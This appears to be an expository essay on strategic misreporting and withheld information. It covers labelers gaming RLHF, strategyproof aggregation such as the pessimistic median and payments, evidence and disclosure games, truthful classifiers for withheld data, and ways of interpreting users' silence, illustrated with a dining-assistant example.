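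Most research on strategic classification, which studies people who change their data to get a better decision, assumes that these people know the algorithm's exact parameters (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024, *Bayesian Strategic Classification*). Suppose a college wants applicants whose honest score is at least 60. It expects everyone to add 10 points by cramming for the exam that counts most, so it raises the bar to 70. An applicant with an honest score of 63 who crams for the wrong exam and gains only 3 points is rejected, although the college wanted her. Ebrahimi and colleagues proved that such mistakes can leave an organization better or worse off than if everyone manipulated the algorithm perfectly. It gains when unqualified people fall short and loses when qualified people do.

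A learner that interprets silence can make larger errors. If a man in the nuclear power round revealed his gender, a learner that expected perfect play against the naive classifier would be certain that he opposed nuclear power, since a man who favored it would have hidden his gender. But with basic instructions, about 70 percent of participants revealed their gender, and common and uncommon participants made similar choices. About 65 percent of the men in the training sample favored nuclear power, so he probably does too, and the naive classifier would be roughly right about him.

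In the pricing experiment, a seller who assumed that every customer lies perfectly would throw away useful data. Perfect liars would all give the answers that led to the lowest price, £1.09, so the seller would learn nothing from the survey. The prices based on the risk group's answers actually averaged £1.93. The seller might do better to rely on film ratings than on risk questions. The ratings were slightly less accurate with honest people, but customers barely distorted them. That advantage would disappear once customers learned which ratings raised the price.

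## Misreporting when several people train one model

Each person in the pricing experiment affected only her own price. When several people train one model, they all get the same compromise, so even people who want to be understood have a reason to exaggerate. If Dana's assistant orders food for her alone, she can get the dish she wants by saying how spicy she likes it. But when it orders one dish for her and two friends to share, her honest answer moves the choice only part of the way toward her taste, so she may ask for something hotter than she wants.

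### Averaging and the median

Suppose that, on a scale from 0 (mild) to 1 (hot), the friends want 0.2 and 0.4 and Dana wants 0.9. The table shows what the assistant orders if it uses the average of their reports and if it uses the median (the middle report).

| What they report | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest: 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The first friend exaggerates: 0, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
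| Dana exaggerates: 0.2, 0.4, 1 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Both exaggerate: 0, 0.4, 1 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

Under averaging, the friend who likes mild food gains by reporting 0, and Dana gains by reporting 1. Once both do this, the friend in the middle can report 0.2 and get the 0.4 she wants. None of them can then gain by changing her report, but Dana is worse off than if they had all told the truth.

The median rule is strategyproof, meaning that no one can gain by misreporting her preferences. Dana gets 0.4 whatever she reports above that, and a report below 0.4 would only make the dish milder. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the friend who wants 0.2, and the friend in the middle already has what she wants. This holds as long as each person prefers dishes closer to her ideal. But the rule ignores how much people care. If a mild dish would ruin Dana's evening and her friends would barely notice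 a hotter one, the assistant still orders 0.4.

### How one labeler can mislead a shared model

Developers of chat assistants combine many people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People called labelers compare pairs of answers. The developer fits a reward function to their choices, then trains the model to give answers that score highly on it.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* examines what happens when labelers want to influence the finished model. Each of k labelers compares n pairs of answers. Her reward for an answer is a weighted sum of its features, such as length or warmth. The developer wants the model with the highest average reward across labelers, while each labeler wants the one that is best for her. She can lie by labeling as if she had different weights.

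In the paper's simplest example, answer A scores 0.5 on each of two features, while answer B scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second. One labeler cares only about the first feature and another only about the second. If both are honest, the developer chooses A, which is worth 0.5 to each of them. B is worth 0.75 to the first labeler and nothing to the second. But if the first labeler pretends to dislike the second feature as much as she likes the first, A appears to be worth nothing to her. The developer then chooses B, and she gets 0.75 instead of 0.5.

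A single liar can also ruin the result for everyone else. Suppose ten labelers each get a reward of 1 from answer A and nothing from answer B, while an eleventh gets nothing from A and 0.01 from B. B also has more bullet points than A, which none of the labelers care about. If the eleventh labeler always picks the answer with more bullet points, the learner infers that she cares about them intensely, because the Boltzmann model treats consistent choices as a sign of strong preferences. If her apparent preference outweighs those of the other ten combined, the developer chooses B, and each of the others loses a reward of 1 so that she can gain 0.01. The paper proves that a well-known RLHF method can fail this badly even with unlimited data, although its example requires the honest labelers' preferences to be mild enough for one extreme claim to outweigh them.

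### Why strategyproof methods can do badly

Making the method strategyproof can also lower the average reward. The paper proves that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, however much data it has.

The proof treats training as an election. Each possible answer is a candidate, and each labeler's rewards follow her ranking, with 1 for her favorite, just under 1 for her second choice and almost 0 for the rest. A strategyproof training method would then be a strategyproof voting rule. But by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, when three or more candidates can win and chance plays no part, a rule is strategyproof only if the same voter always decides the winner.

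Suppose ten labelers train a model and the method always follows the first. Her favorite is A and her second choice is B, while the other nine rank B first and A last. The method picks A, which is worth about 1 in total, although B is worth nearly 10. The theorem doesn't apply to a method that only considers two answers, but such a method fails when everyone dislikes both.

Choosing the deciding labeler at random doesn't solve the problem. If each of the ten has a different favorite but they share a second choice, whoever decides will pick her own favorite, again worth about 1 in total, instead of the compromise, which is worth nearly 10.

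### Taking a median for each feature

To get around this limit, the paper assumes that the developer can set each feature of the model's behavior independently, so that any level of warmth can go with any length. Its "pessimistic median" method then has four steps:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights separately from her own labels.
2. Work out the range of weights that could plausibly have produced those labels.
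3. For each feature, take the median weight across labelers, and do this for every combination of plausible weights.
4. Choose the model that does best under the least favorable of these medians.

The independence assumption turns training into a separate vote on each feature. If the median weight on warmth is positive, the best model is as warm as possible, and if it is negative, as cold as possible. A labeler who likes warmth can therefore only help keep the median above zero, and lying does this no better than reporting honestly. In the example with answers A and B, the features could not be chosen separately, so the first labeler could lie about one to get more of the other.

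With limited data, the method is only approximately strategyproof. Noise in Dana's labels could make a slight liking for warmth look like a dislike, so she may gain a little by exaggerating her liking. The paper proves that her gain is at most roughly proportional to κ√(d/n), where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons she makes, and κ is larger when her comparisons cover the features poorly. Quadrupling her comparisons therefore halves the limit. Guarantees for RLHF usually require good data only about the best model, but a lie could steer training toward any model, so this guarantee requires data that covers every model.

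In the paper's analysis, the remaining exaggeration does no harm because people exaggerate in the direction of their real preferences, which makes the learner less likely to mistake a like for a dislike.

The paper also gives an upper bound on how far the chosen model can fall short of the best one. The bound is roughly √(d/k) plus k√(d/n), with the second term multiplied by another measure of coverage. The first term accounts for the gap between the median and the average, and shrinks as more labelers join. The second accounts for errors in estimating everyone's weights. If the number of labelers doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep these errors from growing.

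Adding labelers will close the gap between the median and the average if tastes are spread symmetrically, but not if they are lopsided. Suppose 60 percent of labelers like emoji slightly, with a weight of 1, and 40 percent hate them, with a weight of −5. The median is 1 and the average is −1.4, so the method favors emoji no matter how many labelers take part.

### Charging people for their influence

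Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, use payments to keep labelers honest. Their labelers report in percentages how much they favor each answer, rather than just picking one. In one example, a labeler favors the first of two answers by 60 to 40, and everyone else favors the second by 80 to 20. The rule for combining their reports takes the lowest percentage anyone gave each answer, 20 and 40, and scales these up to total 100, giving 33 and 67. If the first labeler instead reports 87 and 13, the lowest percentages become 20 and 13, which scale up to the 60 and 40 she wanted.

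Park and colleagues remove this temptation by charging each labeler for the harm her report does to the others, compared with the choice the rule would make without her. For the shared dish, suppose each person's loss in dollars is the square of the distance between the dish and her ideal. The assistant orders the average, which minimizes the total loss. Without Dana, it would order 0.3, and her friends would lose a total of 0.02. With her honest report, it orders 0.5 and they lose 0.10, so she pays 0.08. If she reports 1 instead of 0.9, her own loss falls by 0.026 but her charge rises by 0.029.

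Telling the truth is always her best choice because her own loss plus her charge equals the whole group's loss, minus an amount she can't affect. The rule minimizes the group's loss when she reports truthfully.

This approach finds the best outcome for the group rather than the median, and it works even if features are bundled. But unlike the median, it requires that the developer be able to charge labelers and that everyone's dissatisfaction convert into money at a known rate. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charges as taxes, or that large AI companies could build them into labelers' pay. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that payments are often impractical.

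Other payment schemes mostly address carelessness. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) designs contracts that reward labelers for better work, without assuming they have bad intentions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older "peer prediction" schemes. When nobody can check the truth, these pay people based on how their answers relate to other people's. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) tested several of these schemes on grades that real students gave one another's work, with simulated cheating, and found that some resisted manipulation while others were consistently vulnerable. Even a scheme that works for people who want money could fail with a labeler who would give up her pay to change the model.

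Incentive payments are even harder to apply to unpaid users. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that research on labelers' incentives typically assumes contracted professionals, and it proposes filtering users' feedback for quality instead.

### How large the cost is with real preferences

Ordinary RLHF may be closer to strategyproof than these examples suggest. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study models that choose between two answers with probabilities learned from the labels, instead of always giving the answer with the higher average reward. They prove that when such a model faces the same mix of questions in training and in use, people do as well on average as they would if it picked a labeler at random for each question and copied her choice.

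If labelers always choose the answer they prefer, however slightly, none of them can gain by lying, because a lie could only make the model copy the wrong choice. But if people with mild preferences sometimes choose the other answer, they can gain by exaggerating. Suppose Dana mildly prefers brief answers and picks them 70 percent of the time, while nine other labelers pick them 40 percent of the time. A model that matches their average gives brief answers 43 percent of the time. If Dana always picks the brief answer, this rises to 46 percent.

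A developer can remove this incentive by recording only which answer each labeler prefers and settling each question by a vote. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this method is strategyproof. It avoids the problem in the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem because each question has only two answers and people's gains add up across questions. A chat assistant, however, chooses from a huge number of replies.

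Letting a randomly chosen labeler decide each question is one version of such a vote. In the worst case it loses almost all of the achievable benefit, because the slight preferences of many people can override the strong preferences of a few, as with the emoji. To see how often this matters, the researchers estimated people's preferences from real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the last from 2,387 people. The random-labeler rule lost only a limited share of the best possible total in all four cases, and it lost less where people agreed more. In the chatbot data, it left some people worse off than if the model had chosen at random, but so did ordinary RLHF and the model that maximized the total.

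These findings make the 1/k result less worrying in practice but don't contradict it. They measure how much performance is lost by using a strategyproof rule when people are honest, because the data record ordinary choices rather than attempts to game a rule.

*The Alignment Game* (2025) models two parties who repeatedly select the data a system learns from. It reaches a more favorable result, that neither party can gain by misreporting, whatever the other does. But it also proves that fairness, equal influence and broad coverage conflict with one another in this setting.

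### Skipping comparisons

A labeler can also exaggerate by skipping comparisons, without giving any false labels. Suppose Dana prefers the shorter answer in 70 of 100 comparisons and the longer one in 30. If she skips 20 of those 30, the learner receives 70 choices for the shorter answer and 10 for the longer one. A learner that uses naive inference then more than doubles its estimate of how much she values brevity, from 0.85 to 1.95 on the Boltzmann model's scale. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) shows with real leaderboard data that people can shift a pooled ranking just by choosing which comparisons to supply.

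The pessimistic median's guarantee does not cover labelers who skip comparisons. It assumes that each labeler answers every comparison in a fixed set and so has no control over κ. If Dana could skip every pair that differed in warmth, her labels would reveal nothing about how she feels about warmth, and the guarantee's limit on her gain from misreporting would become infinite. She would not necessarily gain by skipping, though. With plenty of data, skipping selected comparisons only makes her weights look different, and under the median she has no reason to want that. Whether she could gain with limited data is an open question.

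Staying out would not help Dana get a hotter dish. Without her report, the average falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and the median is somewhere between her friends' 0.2 and 0.4. Under Park and colleagues' charges, she would lose 0.36 by staying out but only 0.24, including her payment, by reporting honestly.

Under some voting rules, people can get a better result by not voting, which is known as the no-show paradox. *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences* (2026) finds a high risk of it under a common system that eliminates the weakest candidate in each round and transfers their votes. In simulations with eight to ten candidates, the likelihood of one form of the paradox could exceed 95 percent.

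A rule that discourages lying can still give people a reason to abstain. *It's Not All Black and White* (2025) describes a rule under which everyone's votes together determine which voter gets to decide. A voter who lies without knowing the other votes could lose her own chance to decide. But any vote she casts, even an honest one, might give the decision to someone whose choice she dislikes.

People also stay silent for reasons other than influencing the result, and their silence can shift the median a lot. Suppose five people want 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. If the two who like mild food are too shy or too busy to answer, the median rises from 0.4 to 0.8, while the average rises only from 0.48 to 0.70. If the question were about alcohol, Dana might be one of the people missing. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure how much each labeler's participation helps or harms the others, but they don't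 model the labeler's decision to take part.

### Evidence from real people

Most of these results are proofs. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports no experiments, and Park and colleagues' experiments tested how well reward models fit different labelers, not whether charges kept labelers honest. None of this work observed real labelers trying to steer a model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes labelers as strategic once they understand how the developer combines their answers, but a labeler may never learn this, and one among thousands would gain little influence by misreporting. The studies of single users show that people will try to steer an algorithm, but those people had some idea of how it would use their choices.

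Experiments with other strategyproof rules, under which honesty is always the best choice, suggest that people still don't always report honestly. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (2026) gave parents and students preferences over schools and asked them to submit rankings. Many misreported, even under a strategyproof procedure, and parents were about as honest as students.

Some false reports don't change the outcome. In *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms* (2024), pairs of people divided something between them under several rules. Under almost all of these rules, people could do no better than to report their ideal amount. They often reported something else, but they made a choice that was as good for them as any other much more often than they told the truth. Under two of the rules, they made such a choice nearly 90 percent of the time.

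## Which ways of reading feedback and silence hold up

A median needs reports from several people, so the median rule can't protect an assistant that serves only Dana. Her assistant can still choose how to interpret her feedback and silence, and she can respond to its choice. The earlier example, in which some people have no bank statement to show, is simple enough for an exact comparison of the options.

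### Four rules for one case

As before, budgets are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, three in four people have a bank statement, and everyone wants a high estimate. If the assistant estimates silent people's budgets at s, people who know this and have a statement show it only if their budget is above s.

The mean squared error of a rule is the average squared gap between its estimates and the true budgets. People who show statements add nothing to it, so:

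error = ¼ × [s³ + (1 − s)³] ÷ 3 + ¾ × s³ ÷ 3

The first part comes from people who have no statement, and the second from people who hide one.

An assistant that ignores silence sets s at 0.5, the average budget. Its error is 0.021 + 0.031, or about 0.052. An assistant that assumes the worst sets s at 0. Nobody then hides a statement, but the assistant estimates 0 for everyone who has none, so its error is 0.083. It would have the same error if it ignored all statements and estimated 0.5 for everyone. The equilibrium estimate from Dye's model, 1/3, has an error of 0.028 + 0.009, or about 0.037, the lowest of the three.

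The assistant could also learn what silence means from people who don't yet know that it counts, as I-SABL learns a trainer's habits. Its estimate would depend on those habits. If unaware people show a statement whenever they have one, only people without statements are silent, and the estimate is 0.5. If they hide budgets above 2/3 out of modesty, the estimate is 2/3, and the assistant's error rises to 0.10 once people find out that silence counts and respond. No habits could produce an estimate below 1/3, so in this example a model fitted to unaware people never gives an estimate that is too low and usually gives one that is too high.

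Refitting the model would soon correct this. If the assistant starts at 0.5 and people respond, the average budget of silent people is 0.35. If the assistant adopts that figure and people respond again, the average falls to 0.334, almost exactly the equilibrium estimate. But the assistant can refit only if it learns the budgets of people who stayed silent.

### Why a promise adds nothing here

A learner that announces its rule in advance, and sticks to it, might hope to do better than one that simply makes its best guess after each silence. In this example it can't. Setting the slope of the error formula to zero gives:

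3s² + 2s − 1 = 0, so s = 1/3

The best estimate to announce is therefore the equilibrium estimate. Raising s slightly leads a few more people to hide their budgets, but those budgets are so close to s that the assistant still estimates them almost correctly. So the best s is the average budget of the people who are silent, which the equilibrium estimate already is.

The assistant could make more elaborate promises, such as a reward for people who prove that their budgets are small. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2015) explains why this wouldn't help either. In its example, a dean wants to pay a professor what he is worth, and the professor wants as much as possible. Half of all professors have no evidence and are worth 60 on average. A quarter can prove they are worth 90, and the remaining quarter hide evidence that they are worth only 30. The dean pays anyone who shows nothing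 50, the average worth of the two silent groups combined.

Professors with bad evidence would reveal it only if the dean promised them at least as much as he pays those who stay silent. But his only reason for identifying them is to pay them less. If he promised them 50, they would have no reason to hide their evidence, but he would be paying everyone the same as before.

Hart and colleagues prove that commitment adds nothing in a whole class of such games, under these conditions:

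- A sender can always show everything she has. If she can pass for someone with less evidence, she can also pass for anyone that person could pass for.
- Every sender wants the highest possible reward, whatever her evidence.
- For any mix of senders, the receiver has one ideal reward and does worse the further he moves from it. His payoff also changes smoothly, as it does with squared error.
- Senders show all their evidence when hiding it would gain them nothing, and a receiver who sees unexpected evidence takes it at face value.

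The last condition, called truth-leaning, rules out equilibria in which nobody shows anything because the receiver would assume that anyone who did was hiding something worse. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) reaches the same outcome by ruling out equilibria in which some group of senders could gain by jointly changing what they reveal.

*Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) extends the result to several senders, some of whom may want opposite things. Suppose half of the people with bank statements want to seem rich and the other half want to seem poor, regardless of their budgets. The first group hides small budgets and the second hides large ones, so silent people have an average budget of 0.5. Ignoring silence is then exactly the right rule for an assistant. The paper also proves that the receiver gains nothing by responding at random.

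### When a promise does help

The theorem requires senders to agree on which rewards are better, or to divide into two groups with exactly opposite preferences. People's tastes often don't meet this condition. In a variation by Hart and colleagues, half of all professors have no evidence and are worth 60, and half have evidence that they are worth 30. Those with bad evidence want a salary close to 50, because a higher one brings duties they dislike. If the dean promises nothing, nobody reveals evidence and he pays everyone 45, which is off by 15 each time. If he promises 30 for bad evidence and 70 for none, professors with bad evidence are willing to reveal it. He then pays them what they are worth and overpays the others by 10.

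Commitment can help even more when nobody can check what people say, as with most ratings. In the earlier spice example, Dana wanted her food 0.1 hotter than the assistant would have made it, and the assistant's average squared error was 0.031. If the assistant instead promises to order whatever she asks for, up to a limit of 0.9, she asks for exactly what she wants. The assistant's error falls to about 0.009, and Dana's average loss falls from 0.041 to 0.003. The promise is necessary because the assistant can infer from a request for 0.5 that her taste is 0.4, and it would prefer to order 0.4. If she expected it to do that, she would exaggerate.

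*The (No) Value of Commitment* (Hancart, 2025) shows that a binding promise can help even when everyone agrees on which outcome is best. In restaurant terms, suppose everyone prefers a good table to a middling one and a middling one to a bad one, but people with small budgets are especially keen to avoid the bad table. The assistant promises a middling table to anyone who proves a small budget, and gives silent people a 70 percent chance of the good table and a 30 percent chance of the bad one. People with small budgets now prefer to prove them, and the assistant does better than it could without a promise. Once they have done so, the assistant can infer that the silent people don't have small budgets, and it would rather give them all good tables, so the promise has to be binding.

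Hancart also offers designers a test: when people have a limited number of possible responses, commitment has no benefit if small changes to the best rule never cause a sudden change in the receiver's payoff. The lottery fails this test because if the middling table became slightly less attractive, everyone with a small budget would go back to hiding their budget, and the assistant's payoff would drop suddenly.

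Osun and Ozbay (2025), in *Evidence Games: Lying Aversion and Commitment*, had people play a simple version of the game and found another departure from the theorem, in that commitment changed the outcome. When receivers could commit, they judged senders more accurately, and senders earned more. Their explanation is that some people dislike deceiving others and reveal bad evidence even when it lowers their reward.

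The budget example shows how a learner could use this. Suppose people with statements would accept an estimate up to 0.1 lower rather than hide them. The assistant can then promise an estimate of 0.38 to people who stay silent and at least 0.28 to anyone who shows a statement. Everyone with a statement shows it, and the error falls from 0.037 to 0.030. This works only if people trust the assistant not to lower its estimate to 0.05 when a statement proves that the budget is 0.05.

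Even where commitment adds nothing, the equilibrium estimate can be hard to find. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) describes a fund manager who shows investors his returns from a starting date of his choice. In equilibrium, he sometimes includes a few early losses that he could have left out. If every manager with a poor record showed nothing, investors would think so badly of an empty record that managers with only slightly poor records would do better to show theirs. Investors therefore shouldn't count those early losses against him. If Dana shared her dining history from a date of her choice, an assistant that took each bad rating at face value could make the same mistake.

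Other games, like the earlier one about dinner prices, have many equilibria, and truth-leaning doesn't always narrow them to one. Ali and colleagues find that when a buyer can prove how much a product is worth to her before the seller sets a price, truth-leaning rules out the inefficient equilibria but leaves many that divide the gains differently between buyer and seller.

### People who don't respond to the rule

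So far, everyone with a statement has known the assistant's rule and responded to it perfectly. The experiments on hiding answers from a classifier suggest that many people wouldn't. Suppose only half of those with statements hide them when it pays, and the other half always show them. Fewer of the silent people are then hiding anything, and the right estimate solves:

3s² + 4s − 2 = 0, so s ≈ 0.39

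The other half might instead be too busy to show any statement. The table gives each rule's error in these cases, and the last column gives the best estimate to announce.

| What people with statements do | Silence read as 0.5 | Read as 0 | Read as 1/3 | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hide when it pays | 0.052 | 0.083 | 0.037 | 0.33 |
| Half hide when it pays, half always show | 0.036 | 0.083 | 0.032 | 0.39 |
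| Half hide when it pays, half are too busy | 0.068 | 0.208 | 0.074 | 0.44 |
| All always show | 0.021 | 0.083 | 0.028 | 0.50 |

The equilibrium estimate has an error of 0.032 when the other half are honest, about 0.001 above the lowest possible. But it does worse than ignoring silence when the other half are busy, because it treats them as if they might be hiding something. As with literal and pragmatic learners, a more sophisticated rule can do worse than a simpler one if it assumes the wrong things about people.

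Assuming the worst is the least accurate rule in every row, but it does better when nearly everyone has evidence. If 95 percent of people had statements and all of them responded to the rule, assuming the worst would have an error of 0.0167, slightly below the 0.0173 for an assistant that still used 1/3. An assistant given the true percentage would use 0.18 and have an error of 0.011.

### Rules under which revealing more never hurts

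A learner can also remove people's reason to hide. In the budget example, the assistant could promise to use the higher of 1/3 and the budget a person proves. People with small budgets lose nothing by showing their statements, and the error is still 0.037 because everyone gets the same estimate as before. The assistant also learns how many people have small budgets, as long as it keeps its promise not to use this against them.

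*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* applies the same principle to decisions such as whether to approve a loan. It calls a classifier truthful if leaving out information can never turn a rejection into an acceptance. In its example, a college considers two tests, the SAT and the ACT, and lets applicants leave one out. If the college accepts people who submit only a high ACT score, a truthful classifier must also accept people who submit a high ACT score and a low SAT score, because they could have left the SAT out.

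The researchers built truthful classifiers in three ways:

1. MinCut considers every possible combination of answers and decides which to accept. It makes as few errors as possible, but whenever it accepts an incomplete application, it must also accept every fuller one that someone could have cut down to match it.
2. Hill-Climbing trains several classifiers, each of which needs certain pieces of information, and accepts anyone whom at least one of them accepts. Supplying more information only gives an applicant more chances.
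3. Incentive-compatible logistic regression, or IC-LR, adds up points for each answer. No answer can score below zero and a missing answer scores zero, so an applicant never gains by leaving one out.

MinCut makes the fewest errors when the designer knows how common each combination of information is. When there are many pieces of information, most combinations are too rare to learn from, and MinCut does little better than chance. IC-LR can use many pieces, but it has to ignore anything that counts against an applicant unless the designer recodes it. For example, "has missed payments" could become "has missed no payments", which earns points.

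The researchers tested these methods on credit records from four countries, with equal numbers of good and bad applicants so guessing would be right half the time. They deleted a fifth of the answers at random to represent people who really lacked the information. The table compares IC-LR with ordinary logistic regression, which replaces each missing answer with the average or most common answer. Both methods used all the available information, sorted into categories.

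| Records | Ordinary, honest applicants | Ordinary, strategic applicants | IC-LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.9% | 72.3% | 80.5% |
| Germany | 65.9% | 55.4% | 65.3% |
| Poland | 78.3% | 50.3% | 77.3% |
| Taiwan | 69.7% | 50.1% | 66.7% |

IC-LR is 0.4 to 3 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary method when applicants are honest, but 8 to 27 points more accurate when they are strategic. In the Polish and Taiwanese records, strategic applicants make the ordinary method almost useless.

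Ordinary methods don't always fail so badly. In the Australian records, strategic applicants barely affected the ordinary method when it used only four pieces of information, unsorted into categories. The values it filled in for missing information happened to count against applicants, so they usually had no reason to leave anything out. A designer could check whether a system's filled-in values have this effect before replacing it.

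No real applicants took part. The simulated strategic applicants knew the classifier exactly and always found the best answers to leave out. The ordinary method would probably lose less with people like those in the six-question game, only about a third of whom chose the best set of answers to hide. The researchers also trained every classifier on honest records, which a system already in use may not have. Their methods assume that everyone wants the same decision, such as getting a loan. People want different spice levels, so a designer couldn't build a truthful classifier for tastes this way.

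### Assuming nothing about silence

All of these rules depend on an explanation of why people are silent. The economist Charles Manski developed methods that work without one, by giving a range of answers consistent with the data.

In the earlier example, Dana gave a thumbs-up after 40 of 100 dinners, so she may have liked anywhere from 40 to 100 percent of them. The range is always as wide as the share of missing ratings, so it spans more than 99 percentage points for a chat assistant whose users rate fewer than one reply in a hundred.

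The range can still be useful when more people respond. In Dellarocas and Wood's eBay data, 67 percent of buyers left positive ratings and 32 percent left none, so between 67 and 99 percent were satisfied. Their model's estimate of 79 percent is within this range. The range holds whatever the reasons for silence, but it assumes that the ratings buyers did leave were truthful.

Adding one weak assumption can narrow the range. In the budget example, when the assistant reads silence as a budget of 1/3, half of all people show statements, and their budgets average 2/3. The average for everyone could be anywhere from 1/3 to 5/6. If the assistant assumes only that silent people aren't richer on average than those who show statements, the upper limit falls to 2/3. That assumption is reasonable when everyone wants to seem rich, but there is no similar assumption for spice.

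For one silent person, the range is 0 to 1. To minimize its largest possible error, the assistant should estimate 0.5, which can be wrong by at most 0.5. An estimate of 1/3 can be wrong by 2/3, and an estimate of 0 can be wrong by 1. Assuming the worst about a person is therefore not the cautious choice when her silence may have an innocent explanation.

### People with nothing to hide

A common objection to skeptical inference is that it punishes people who were busy, had nothing to show or wanted privacy, and the budget example supports this objection. Someone with a budget of 0.9 and no bank statement gets an estimate of 0.5 from an assistant that ignores silence, 0.33 from one that uses the equilibrium estimate and 0 from one that assumes the worst. An estimate can be accurate for silent people on average and still be too low for her.

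The college in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* faces the same problem. Ideally it would accept an applicant who took only the ACT and did well. But in the paper's example, the most accurate truthful classifier rejects her, because accepting her would also let in people who hid a low SAT score. The researchers acknowledge that their methods may hurt people with more missing data, such as immigrants without a credit history. They say this is partly unavoidable, because if people could get in without supplying any information, everyone could get in by withholding all of it.

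Hart and colleagues apply their theorem to the right to remain silent, which in the United States bars judges and juries from treating a defendant's refusal to give information as a sign of guilt. They argue that courts should be free to draw inferences from silence, since the best rule a receiver could commit to involves the same inferences as the equilibrium. This follows only if the sole aim is to make each judgment as accurate as possible, with no extra weight given to harming an innocent person and none to privacy. The argument also assumes that people who stay silent understand how others will interpret their silence.

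A designer who wants to protect silent people by ignoring their silence can calculate the effect on accuracy. If everyone with a statement responds to the rule, the assistant's error rises from 0.037 to 0.052, and its average estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.59 because people with small budgets can now pass as average. If good tables are limited, some will go to these people instead of to people who proved larger budgets. But if half of the people with statements are too busy to show them, ignoring silence is kinder and more accurate than estimating silent people's budgets at 1/3.

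The case for ignoring silence is stronger when it concerns Dana's drinking. Ignoring her silence makes the assistant's restaurant recommendations a little less accurate, but drawing conclusions from it takes away her control over something she considers private. *I Prefer Not To Say* proposes ignoring what people withhold, but this would protect Dana only if the assistant also drew no conclusions about her drinking from her other answers, such as her ratings of juice bars.

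### Whether to publish the rule

Announcing a rule may lead people to exploit it. This is a serious problem for a model fitted to people who were unaware of the rule, because its accuracy depends on their not responding to it. The equilibrium estimate already accounts for their response, and people gain nothing by withholding information from a truthful classifier.

Secrecy can make the assistant less accurate. Suppose it secretly estimates a silent person's budget at 1/3, while people expect it to use 1/2. People with budgets between 1/3 and 1/2 then hide their statements, even though they would do better to show them, and the assistant's error rises slightly, from 0.037 to 0.038. Secrecy would help only if people expected a lower estimate than the one the assistant used. If they all feared an estimate of 0, everyone with a statement would show it, and the assistant could secretly use 1/2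 and have an error of 0.021 until people found out.

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied secret decision rules when people can change their data as well as hide it. In their model, applicants can't see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of earlier ones, as students might rely on past admission cutoffs. Each older rule counts γ times as much as the one after it.

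In this model, people still manipulate their data when the rule is hidden, but their changes are harder to predict. An applicant may change her data because an older rule would have accepted her, even though she would fail under the current rule and would leave her data alone if she knew that. Shao and colleagues prove that in some cases the decision-maker makes about 1/(1 − γ) times as many mistakes as it would with a public rule, or ten times as many if γ is 0.9. In other cases, the multiplier is the largest number of different honest profiles that people could change to look the same. These are worst-case results, so they show that secrecy can greatly increase mistakes, not that it usually does. They apply to learners that don't randomize, and they assume that some rule would classify everyone correctly if people knew it.

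### Asking directly

An assistant that doesn't know what a silence means can ask. Asking helps most with busy people. In the earlier table, if all the busy people who have statements showed them when asked, the error from using 1/3 would fall from 0.074 to 0.032. Asking wouldn't help with people who hide their statements, because they can say they have none and the assistant can't check.

The assistant doesn't need to ask about every dinner, but it should choose which ones to ask about at random. If it asked only about dinners it suspected had gone badly, the answers wouldn't represent the others, and Dana could guess its suspicion from being asked. Suppose it asks her about a random selection of the 60 dinners she didn't rate. She says she liked half of them and disliked 30 percent, and she doesn't answer about the remaining 20 percent. If the selection is large enough to be representative,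 she liked between 50 and 70 percent of the unrated dinners. The range for all 100 dinners narrows from 40–100 percent to 70–82 percent, without any assumption about why she sometimes doesn't answer.

The assistant can also promise not to infer anything from silence when it hasn't asked a question, if it asks its questions at random. Dana can then ignore the rating buttons on a busy night without affecting what the assistant concludes about her preferences. But she may still lie in her answers, and the assistant can't detect this unless her later behavior contradicts them.

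Direct questions work badly for secrets. If the assistant asks Dana whether she drinks and she refuses to answer, her refusal probably reveals more than never mentioning wine would. Survey researchers handle such questions with a method called randomized response. In one version, each person privately flips a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. If 60 percent of users say "yes" when asked whether they have given up alcohol, about 50 percent said it because they flipped heads. The other 10 percent came from the half who told the truth, so about 20 percent of users have really given up alcohol. A "yes" from Dana would raise the probability that she has done so only from 20 to 33 percent.

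This would tell the assistant what share of its users don't drink, which it didn't know earlier. But it could also use that share to interpret Dana's silence about wine. If half of all drinkers mention wine and non-drinkers never do, her silence alone would imply a 33 percent probability that she doesn't drink, the same as a "yes" would. She would have good reason to take part only if the assistant also promised not to draw that inference.
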